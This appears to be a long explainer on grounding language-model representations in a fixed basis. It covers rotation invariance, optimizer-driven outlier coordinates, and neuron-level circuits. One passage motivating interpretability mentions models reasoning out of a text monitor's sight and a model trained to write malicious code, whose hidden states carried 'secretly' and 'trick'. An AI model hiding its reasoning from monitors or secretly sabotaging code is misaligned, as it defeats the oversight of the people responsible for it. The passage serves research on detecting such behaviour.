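# Grounding a language model's internal representations in a fixed basis, and why the grounding is specific to each model

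## What it means to ground a model's representations in a basis

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Between the text that goes in and the prediction that comes out, it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any position in those lists. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put it, the vectors hold rich information about the computation, but as raw numbers "they are opaque to a human reader". Grounding a model's representations means choosing a set of reference directions, finding out what each one stands for, and rewriting the model's vectors as amounts of those directions. (Philosophers use "symbol grounding" for a different problem, the relation between words and things.)

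Grounding a model's representations in a basis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network from its internal workings as well as its answers. A set of directions that works on one model usually fails on another, even when the two models behave similarly.

### Where the numbers live

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. It then carries one vector per token position through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, but the stream itself does no processing. The vector may have hundreds of entries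 in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that in "the capital of France is" the vector at "is" can pick up something from the vector at "France". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), works on each position separately. Writing r for the residual stream, a for what attention adds and m for what the MLP adds, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the update at layer i as

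r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product contains a score for each token, and a higher score means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons. Many recent models, the Llama and OLMo families among them, use a gated type known as SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out its arithmetic. Every neuron has three vectors that stay fixed once training ends: a gate vector, an input vector (the "up-projection") and an output vector. If x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, then

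activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

amount added to the stream = activation × w_out

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries and is large when two vectors point the same way. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It stays close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative, so it acts as a gate. If the gate product is 2 and the input product is 3, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. If the input product is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If the gate product is −5, the gate is nearly shut, and an input product of 3 gives an activation of about −0.1.

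A given neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever the text. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 about a hundred neurons per dimension could have written to the stream.

### A quarter turn

A basis is a set of directions that lets us write every vector as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. The numbers in a computer's memory are already coordinates in some basis, but that basis isn't necessarily meaningful.

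Suppose a model's internal state has two dimensions and its value is (3, 4). Rotating the plane 90 degrees counter-clockwise sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the state becomes (−4, 3). Its length is still 5. A second state, (4, 3), becomes (−3, 4), and the dot product of the two states is still 24, so the angle between them is also unchanged. The rotation preserves every relation among the states but changes their coordinates. A tool that reads coordinate 1 of the first state now gets −4 instead of 3. If a value above 2 on that coordinate meant "this text is in French" before the rotation, the tool would now wrongly report that the same text is not in French.

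If we know the rotation, we can repair the tool by applying the same rotation to its reading direction. The direction changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the tool returns 3 again.

The residual stream permits exactly this kind of turn. One can rotate every matrix that touches it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the model's behaviour stays the same. In their terms the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no axes that the architecture makes special. The numbers inside an MLP are a different matter, because Swish acts on each of them separately and a rotation beforehand would change the result. (The rule for the stream is not perfect in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a few stream coordinates that take enormous values, and provisionally blamed Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each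 stored weight separately.)

Interpretability researchers also use "basis" loosely, for sets with more directions than the space has dimensions. Such a set is called overcomplete, and it can describe the same state in more than one way. If we add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), to the two axes of the example, the state (3, 4) is still three times the first axis plus four times the second, but it is also five times the new direction, and infinitely many other combinations of the three produce it too. The state's coordinates are therefore undefined until a further rule selects one description. The usual rule is sparsity, which favours the description with the fewest non-zero entries, in this case five times the new direction.

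### Features and superposition

The case for overcomplete sets depends on what the directions should stand for. The standard answer is features, which are properties of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formally defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers. Such a function might record whether a text is a question, is about dogs, or is positive in sentiment. On this definition a feature does not depend on any model, so two models could both represent "about dogs" without using the same direction for it.

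The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features have directions. It treats a model's state as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's current value. The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers some features, and a strong version, which covers all or nearly all. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a multi-institution review, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find support for the weak version in the success of simple linear classifiers and of steering (pushing a model's state along a direction to change its behaviour). They also cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

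Researchers have not settled on how to word the hypothesis, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about the months of the year, which models arrange in a circle. Some took this as evidence against features with one direction each. The paper shows that such circles can also arise when a network compresses and rebuilds ordinary one-direction features, so the circles alone do not show whether each feature has one direction.

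According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can store more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Exactly perpendicular directions could not outnumber the dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. Interference is low when only a few features are active at a time, and small networks trained on artificial data do learn to store features this way.

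Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions a model needs to represent a given number of features. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active in any one text, and d the number of dimensions. If any decoder is allowed, a d on the order of k·log(m/k) is enough. If each feature has to be readable by a single dot product, a d on the order of k²·log m is enough, and they prove that this is close to the minimum. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k, because d depends on m only through its logarithm. Doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions when features are read by dot products, compared with about twice as many when any decoder is allowed.

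None of this establishes that large language models use superposition, or where they might use it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic examples of neurons with unrelated functions had more ordinary causes, such as flaws in the architecture of an early image model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not among the MLP neurons.

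### What a grounding has to supply

A usable grounding needs directions, a meaning for each direction, a rule for reading coordinates, and some stability. People can easily mistake one or two of these for a complete grounding.

The quarter turn shows why the stream's own axes are unsuitable as directions. Giving a direction a meaning is also hard, because a direction has both causes and effects, and a label may fit only one of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron never mentions John. The neuron's inputs seem unrelated, even though its effect on the output is simple.

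The reading rule, which people most often leave implicit, can use a different vector for a feature than the one the model writes it with. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and the current state is (3, 4), which is five units of "happy" and no "cat". The dot product of this state with the "cat" writing vector is 3, which wrongly indicates that "cat" is present. Using (1, −0.75) as the reading vector instead gives 3 − 3 = 0, as it should, and a state with one unit of "cat" still gives 1. Garg and colleagues show that each reading vector needs to be nearly at right angles to the writing vectors of the *other* features, though the writing vectors may overlap one another heavily.

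A stable basis should have the same directions when it is fitted to the same model a second time, and if the model changes, it should be possible to trace what happened to those directions. Neither is guaranteed. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries of directions fitted on general training text mostly lack a good entry for "refusing a harmful request", while dictionaries fitted on chat transcripts have one. The directions therefore depend partly on the data chosen for the fit.

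### Why people want one

The practical aims of grounding are to read what a model is computing, monitor it for signs of trouble, and edit it. Monitoring has become more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text can catch less. Reading the model's internal states can catch some of what that monitor misses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports finding the words "secretly" and "trick" in the intermediate states of a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code.

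Editing uses the same directions to change the model's behaviour, by adding some of a vector to the residual stream or removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models this way with the output vectors of single neurons, which worked about as well as trained vectors.

Grounding a model also takes considerable work. Learning a dictionary means training a separate small network for each layer one wants to study, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that this network typically has more parameters than the layer itself. The dictionary's entries then need labels. Developers replace their models often, and if this work has to start over with each new model, monitoring will tend to lag behind. A grounding that carried over to new models would therefore be much more useful.

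### The candidates, and how to test them

There are four main proposals for where the reference directions should come from.

- The model's own neurons come with fixed output vectors and activations that anyone can read off, so Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, can study them without first training a second network.
- A learned dictionary, usually from a sparse autoencoder, is an overcomplete set of directions that a small network finds by learning to rebuild the model's states from a few active entries at a time.
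- The vocabulary supplies one direction per token, with the token itself as the label, by way of the unembedding or a corrected version of it for earlier layers.
- An imposed basis comes from changing the training itself, so that the model has to organise its states along directions that people can identify from the outset.

Some researchers don't use a basis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe a state in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the state from the description. This produces readable text, but no coordinates that can be compared across states or models.

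Any of the four candidates is a *fixed* basis only to the extent that it stays the same when other things change. The easiest test is to repeat the fit on the same model with a different seed (the random number that sets the starting point) or different data, and check whether the same features return. A harder test follows one model across its layers, through training, and into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. A candidate might fail this test, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that feature directions can drift between layers and even between languages. The hardest test compares separately trained models and checks whether their directions match after a suitable rotation. If they do, developers could transfer a full set of labels from an old model to a new one by computing a single matrix.

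## Why internal coordinates differ from one model to the next

If two models differed only by a rotation, a single matrix could move a full set of labels from one to the other. Such a pair is easy to build, because rotating a model's residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behavior. Almost every number stored in the rotated copy is different, so there is no architectural reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in two models, or to mean anything at all.

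### Rotating a whole model

A matrix Q is orthogonal if its transpose undoes it, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Multiplying a vector by Q rotates or reflects it, preserving lengths and angles. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any such Q can be applied to a transformer without changing its output, as long as the model normalises its stream with RMSNorm, which divides each state by its root-mean-square size. The proof tracks the state as a text passes through the network, where r is the state in the original model.

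1. Replace each token's starting vector e with Qe. The copy's stream then starts at Qr.
2. A rotation leaves the length of a state unchanged, so normalising Qr gives Q times the normalised r. Call the normalised state x, so the copy now holds Qx.
3. Replace every matrix A that reads from the stream with AQᵀ. The copy computes AQᵀQx, which equals Ax. Its neurons and attention heads receive exactly the numbers they received in the original, so they produce the same result h.
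4. Replace every matrix B that writes to the stream with QB. Where the original adds Bh, the copy adds QBh.
5. The copy's new state is Qr + QBh = Q(r + Bh), which is the original's new state, rotated. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for every layer.
6. Replace the unembedding U with UQᵀ. The copy's scores are UQᵀQr = Ur, the same as before.

Every layer has to use the same Q, because the stream at layer 20 is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

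The quarter turn from earlier, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), gives a numerical example of the cancellation if we leave out normalisation. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and a neuron that passes positive inputs on unchanged has the input vector (1, 0.5). Its activation is 3 + 2 = 5. Its output vector is (0.2, 0), so it adds (1, 0) and the state becomes (4, 4). A token whose unembedding row is (1, 1) then scores 8. In the rotated copy, the state is (−4, 3) and the neuron's input vector is (−0.5, 1), so its activation is 2 + 3 = 5 again. Its output vector is (0, 0.2), so it adds (0, 1) and the state becomes (−4, 4), which is the quarter turn of (4, 4). The token's row is now (−1, 1), and its score is still 8.

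A real model's internal space can be rotated in far more ways. Specifying a rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million independent numbers, and every choice of those numbers gives a working copy of the model.

### What normalisation changes

After dividing by the size of the state, most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. This complicates the proof because applying the gains before a rotation can give a different result from applying them after it. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4), and a quarter turn then gives (−4, 6). Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−4, 3), which the gains turn into (−8, 3). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one can fold the gains into the matrix that reads the stream next, by multiplying each column of that matrix by the matching gain.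 The model then computes the same thing with all its gains set to 1, so the proof applies.

LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of a state's entries from every entry. This removes the part of the state along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from the others. For example, (−4, 3) is a quarter turn of (3, 4), but LayerNorm's mean subtraction turns them into (−3.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are not a quarter turn apart. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the embedding and every writing matrix by I − (1/D)11ᵀ, where D is the number of dimensions and 1 is the all-ones vector, so that everything written to the state already has mean zero. Once they also fold in the gains, only plain RMSNorm is left. The exception is small anyway, because it concerns one direction out of thousands, and if every component subtracts the mean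 before it reads, whatever the model writes along that direction has no effect.

Engineers already use this identity to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model so that the directions with the least variation come last, then remove those directions. This cut up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same identity to prepare models for 4-bit arithmetic, since a rotation spreads unusually large values over many coordinates. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to a 200-million-parameter model with a loss of about 3.02 nats. On average, the loss rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different seeds.

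### The other freedoms

Reordering the neurons inside an MLP layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged, provided each neuron's gate, input and output vectors move together. For example, neuron 300 could become neuron 12.

A gated neuron can also be rescaled without changing what it adds to the stream. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) does this by multiplying the input vector by a nonzero number c, dividing the output vector by c, and leaving the gate vector alone. With c = 2, the activation of 5.3 from the earlier example becomes 10.6, but the output vector is half as long, so the contribution is the same. With c = −1, every activation changes sign and the output vector points the other way. A statement like "this neuron is strongly positive on French text" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of sign and scale, and anyone comparing activations across models has to fix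 a convention first. Neurons still can't be rotated into one another, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the multiplication by the gate prevents this as much as Swish does.

Attention heads allow more changes of coordinates. A head turns each state into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product between the query at one position and the key at another sets how much of the value moves between them, and an output matrix writes the result to the stream. The query and key matrices affect the model only through their product, so one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys without changing the output. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, add that the heads can be reordered. They cite a theorem that two plain attention layers that compute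 the same function can differ only in these ways, leaving aside a negligible set of unusual weights.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the possible changes of basis for the query and key matrices. It encodes the distance between two tokens by grouping the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because this rotation comes between the query and key matrices, a change of basis cancels only if applying it before or after the rotation gives the same result. Tran and colleagues show that a change of basis can therefore rotate each pair and stretch it uniformly, but nothing else. For a head with 128 entries, the number of free parameters in the change of basis falls from 16,384 to 128. The rotation does not restrict the value and output matrices, although heads that share one set of values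 must also share a change of basis.

All of these changes can be made at once. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this for a layer in which the stream and heads are rotated and the neurons are reordered.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws a rule for interpretability from such symmetries. If a measurement changes when the weights change but the function doesn't, it describes those weights, not the function they compute. The paper's example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Stretching the keys inside a head changes those similarities, so two models with identical behaviour could discard different tokens.

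The rule also affects how to repair a grounding. In the stream, the same rotation matrix Q updates both reading and writing vectors. Inside a head, where stretches are possible, a writing vector v becomes Av, while the matching reading vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Using A for both would give wrong readings.

Yao and colleagues accept that a developer has one actual set of weights and can study its geometry directly. But they add that the developer has to show that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything beyond the run that produced those weights.

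### From exact copies to separate training runs

The algebra proves that a rotated copy of a model behaves identically. Whether two models with similar behaviour are rotated copies of each other is a separate, empirical question, which researchers have studied by fitting rotations between trained models. The completeness theorem for attention doesn't settle it, because the theorem requires two layers to compute exactly the same function, and layers from separately trained models never quite do.

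Theory can explain how a single model gets its orientation. Developers usually draw each starting weight independently at random from the same bell curve. The resulting distribution is the same in every direction, so a starting point and its rotated version are equally likely. Suppose the model is then trained with plain gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A model and its rotated copy have the same loss, so the copy's gradient is the original's gradient, rotated. If both are trained on the same data in the same order, the copy remains a rotated copy after every step, through the end of training. Every orientation of the final model was therefore equally likely, and the random seed determined which one it got.

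Two real runs with different seeds, though, start from unrelated random weights rather than rotated versions of the same weights. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect different orientations, but it doesn't imply that the models differ only in orientation.

The argument also requires the training rule to commute with rotation, meaning that rotating and then taking a step must give the same result as taking the step and then rotating. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) worked out which rules commute for pairs of matrices that affect the model only through their product, like the query and key matrices of a head. Gradient descent commutes with rotation, with or without momentum, and so do the newer optimizers Muon and Shampoo, but Adam, RMSProp and Lion do not. This is a serious gap in the argument, because Adam and its variant AdamW are still the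 dominant optimizers according to *MUON+* (2026), even though Muon has reached production models such as Kimi and GLM.

Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates because Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. On the first step, every entry of the update therefore has the same size, and only its sign depends on the gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4), gradient descent steps by (3, 4) and Adam steps by (1, 1), up to the learning rate and an overall minus sign. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (−0.71, 4.95), for which Adam steps by (−1, 1). If Adam commuted with the rotation, it would instead step by (1, 1) rotated by 45 degrees, which is (0, 1.41).

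A 90-degree turn works because it only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign. The gradient becomes (−4, 3) and the step becomes (−1, 1), which is (1, 1) turned by 90 degrees. Singh notes that Adam commutes with such reorderings and sign flips, but not with rotations in general.

Muon avoids the problem because it has no fixed axes. It breaks the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength, and sets all the strengths to 1. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that several recent optimizers, including Muon, can be written as simpler rules that work in rotated coordinates. The gradient supplies Muon's coordinates, so they rotate with the model.

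Singh also trained pairs of small transformers that were identical except for a rotation inside each head, so both models in a pair initially computed the same function. The pairs remained equivalent when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56% of their size. They had become different functions only because their initial weights were written in different coordinates.

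### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would be unlikely if features were oriented at random, because a strong feature would usually spread over the whole stream. Each coordinate would then hold about 1/√d of the feature's size, where d is the number of dimensions, which is just under 3% for 1,280 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues, investigating the cause, found that in their own 200-million-parameter model, with a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded a threshold of 6 at some point in the test text.

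Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold and measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, the entries of a state should look like draws from a bell curve, so their kurtosis should be close to 3. In the trained model it was far higher. After a random rotation of the same states it was almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails depended on the model's own axes. A high kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 3 doesn't quite rule this out.

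LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, but replacing it with a version that subtracts no mean and uses one gain for all coordinates made the tails, if anything, heavier. Another possible cause was the limited precision with which computers store numbers, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. The evidence against this comes from two models trained with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. In one model all layers shared a rotation, and in the other each layer had its own. Both models learned as well as the ordinary model, which would be surprising if precision made the standard axes valuable, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3.

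The shared-rotation model still had heavy tails in the coordinates where its layers compute, but the model with separate rotations had only slight ones. Outliers apparently depend on many layers working in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam provisionally because they had reached it only by elimination.

The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent using a small batch of data for each step. A replication did this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the model had to be small.

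*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2-type models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp and about 3 for SGD. This comparison alone is inconclusive, because the SGD model was also the worst at predicting text and might have learned too little to develop outliers. The 12-million-parameter test addresses this concern, at least for a tiny model, because it compared models at matched loss. The paper's stronger evidence comes from OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that keeps its running estimates in randomly rotated coordinates. OrthoAdam removed the outliers without making the model worse.

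Adam is a cause of the outliers, but probably not the only one at larger scale. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of 1,819, and one trained entirely with Muon still had 361. Only a combination of Muon, a single shared gain in each normalisation step, and an extra matrix next to the embeddings brought it down to 0.04. Park and colleagues attribute the outliers that remained with Muon to separate gains for each coordinate and to the embeddings, which they trained with Adam in most runs to save computation. Kaul and colleagues had already found that a single gain doesn't help if the model is still trained with Adam.

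A good model does not seem to need the special axes, since the rotated models trained well. Adam does appear to benefit from some coordinates being the way they are, though not from those of the stream. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the space of all the weights at random and found that Adam then trained transformers less well, although some more structured rotations did no harm or even helped.

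### Special axes without shared meanings

Adam does not supply the fixed basis that the architecture lacks. Even if the axes of the stream are special in every Adam-trained model, an axis in one model need not correspond to the same-numbered axis in another.

Adam commutes with reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, and the random start doesn't favour any coordinate. The chance argument therefore also applies to this smaller set of changes. Adam can make features line up with axes, but which axis a feature lines up with still depends on the random seed. A feature on coordinate 17 in one run could equally well have ended up on coordinate 902 with its sign reversed.

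*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest activations in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Up to about step 5,400, these activations moved between coordinates, and later they settled on a small, fixed set. The paper studied low-precision arithmetic and did not compare random seeds, but if the largest activations take thousands of steps to settle, they are unlikely to settle on the same coordinates in every run.

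The outliers may also have little content that models could have in common. The same coordinates are large whatever the text, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of the optimizer and don't represent any meaningful feature. A label such as "about dogs" would make no sense for such a coordinate.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the axes of two models match, allowing for any order and either sign, using 12 models from six families. The researchers recorded the models' states on 627 sentences, paired each coordinate of one model with its best-correlated coordinate in another, and measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's coordinates before pairing. The difference is tiny, but it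 had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be noise. For two copies of the same model trained from different seeds, the correlation was 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similarly small amount.

de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", and they found a similar advantage over random rotations when they compared the axes with linguistic features and with recordings of brain activity. For grounding, though, the size of the effect matters more than its consistency. More than nine tenths of the agreement between two models' axes remains after a random rotation, and a rotation fitted to the data matches the models better than their own axes do. Nobody could transfer labels from coordinate to coordinate on that basis.

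Some structure in the residual stream does not depend on the choice of axes. In a 2026 post, Guda describes each state relative to the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict. Rotating the stream means rotating the unembedding too, so this reference direction rotates with the states. That makes it a more reliable reference than a coordinate number, although Guda finds that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which states vary most, so most of that variation is along other directions.

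### Differences that no rotation removes

Rotations, reorderings and sign flips are harmless in principle because one matrix can undo them, but other differences between models can't be undone this way, and they affect different steps of a grounding. Broadly, the steps are choosing where in the model to read, collecting states on a set of texts, finding directions, labeling them, and setting a rule for measuring how much of each direction is present in a new state.

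Models of different widths are the clearest case, because no rotation turns a vector with 2,048 entries into one with 4,096. A rectangular matrix can, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a suitable one widens a model without changing its function. But a model trained at the larger width isn't just a padded version of the smaller one, and may use the extra dimensions for features that the smaller model lacks, so the directions have to be found again. It may be possible to reuse the labels by running both models on the same texts and looking for directions that respond alike.

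Moving to a model with a different number of layers means choosing layers again. Layer 12 of a 24-layer model has no fixed counterpart in a 36-layer model. The layer halfway through is a natural guess, but only a guess. Yao and colleagues warn that even within one model, a direction from one layer doesn't carry over to another just because the vectors at both layers have the same number of entries. After choosing new layers, one has to fit the directions there.

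Fitting a map between two models requires pairs of corresponding states, which are harder to collect when the models use different tokenizers. If one model treats a long word as a single token and the other splits it into three, their token positions no longer match. Whoever fits the map then has to choose which positions to pair, such as those where a word ends in both models. A new tokenizer also changes the vocabulary, so a grounding in the vocabulary needs a new list of labels.

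Changes to the training data mostly affect the labels given to directions. A model that saw little computer code may have no direction for an unclosed bracket, and a direction that looks familiar may respond to a broader or narrower set of texts than it did in the earlier model. Two models can respond the same way to every text in a sample but differently to texts outside it, so a check of the labels has to include the kinds of text that were new or missing in training. New features also require fitting new directions.

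A model's architecture determines which components can be read. Switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm changes only the folding described above. Switching from ordinary to gated neurons changes the reading rule, because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative and its sign is a matter of convention. Some models, such as Mamba, have no attention heads, so labels for heads don't apply and one has to choose again where to read.

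Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is the mildest of these changes. It starts from the old model's weights, so width, depth and usually the tokenizer stay the same, and the old coordinates are a reasonable first guess. The labels and the reading rule still need checking on the new model's own conversations. The old threshold may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests, and behaviour that the training introduced, such as refusing a request, may need a direction that nobody had looked for.

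## The case for the model's own neurons

Most of the changes just described require a developer to fit new directions. Neurons need no fitting because their output vectors are already in the weights. Their axes are also nearly fixed, since a developer can reorder or rescale a layer's neurons but can't rotate them into one another.

The contributions of an MLP's neurons also add up to exactly what the MLP writes to the stream. A learned dictionary only approximates a model's states, and Arora and colleagues object that the part it misses ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, for a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors are heavily overcomplete. The coordinates still need no sparsity rule, because each neuron's activation is already the amount of its output vector that it added.

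Neurons can't describe all of the residual stream, because attention and the token embeddings also write to it. Neurons' axes are special, but that doesn't necessarily make them meaningful. The stream's outlier coordinates are special too, and they seem to mean nothing. Whether neurons are more meaningful has to be tested, and for about a decade most experiments suggested that they weren't.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

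The early work was on image classifiers. InceptionV1, the most closely studied, had a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it appears to respond to several unrelated things. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single neurons in the vision models they examined seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If that held generally, the neuron axes would be no better a basis than rotated ones.

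The neurons of language models looked just as bad. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field moved to learned dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, supported the move. It reports an inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random dictionary features, in which the neurons were significantly less interpretable.

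Cammarata helped produce the image evidence and now thinks the field misread it. In the circuit that introduced superposition, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as though the network had stored it there for later layers to recover, but no later neuron uses that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, apparently because of a flaw in the network's architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

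That is a good reason to stop citing the cat-and-car neuron. But it doesn't apply to the low scores of 2023, which came from language models, so the case for neurons in those models depends on newer measurements.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can count the neurons needed to reproduce a behaviour without first interpreting them. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". Harder versions put a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence types, they selected the important neurons using 300 pairs of examples and tested them on 40 others.

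The measure is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this gap, kept the top few, and held every other neuron at its average activation. The neurons they kept form a circuit, and its faithfulness is

(gap with only the circuit working − gap with nothing working) / (gap in the whole model − gap with nothing working)

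If the whole model had a gap of 4, the fully disabled model a gap of 0, and the circuit a gap of 3.8, the faithfulness would be 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, which disables only the circuit. Disabling a good circuit should leave a gap close to that of the fully disabled model.

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the behaviour, and one of about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' advantage in earlier comparisons to two choices. First, those studies measured the MLP's output after its conversion into the residual stream's coordinates, which mixes the neurons' contributions. Measuring the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the difference came from the second choice, the method for ranking neurons.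 The usual method estimates each neuron's effect from several noisy gradient calculations. Arora and colleagues instead used a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear and needs only one calculation.

The factor of 100 is the best evidence here that the neuron axes matter, because it compares two descriptions of the same layer doing the same task. Subject–verb agreement is an easy behaviour, though, and the sentences came from templates.

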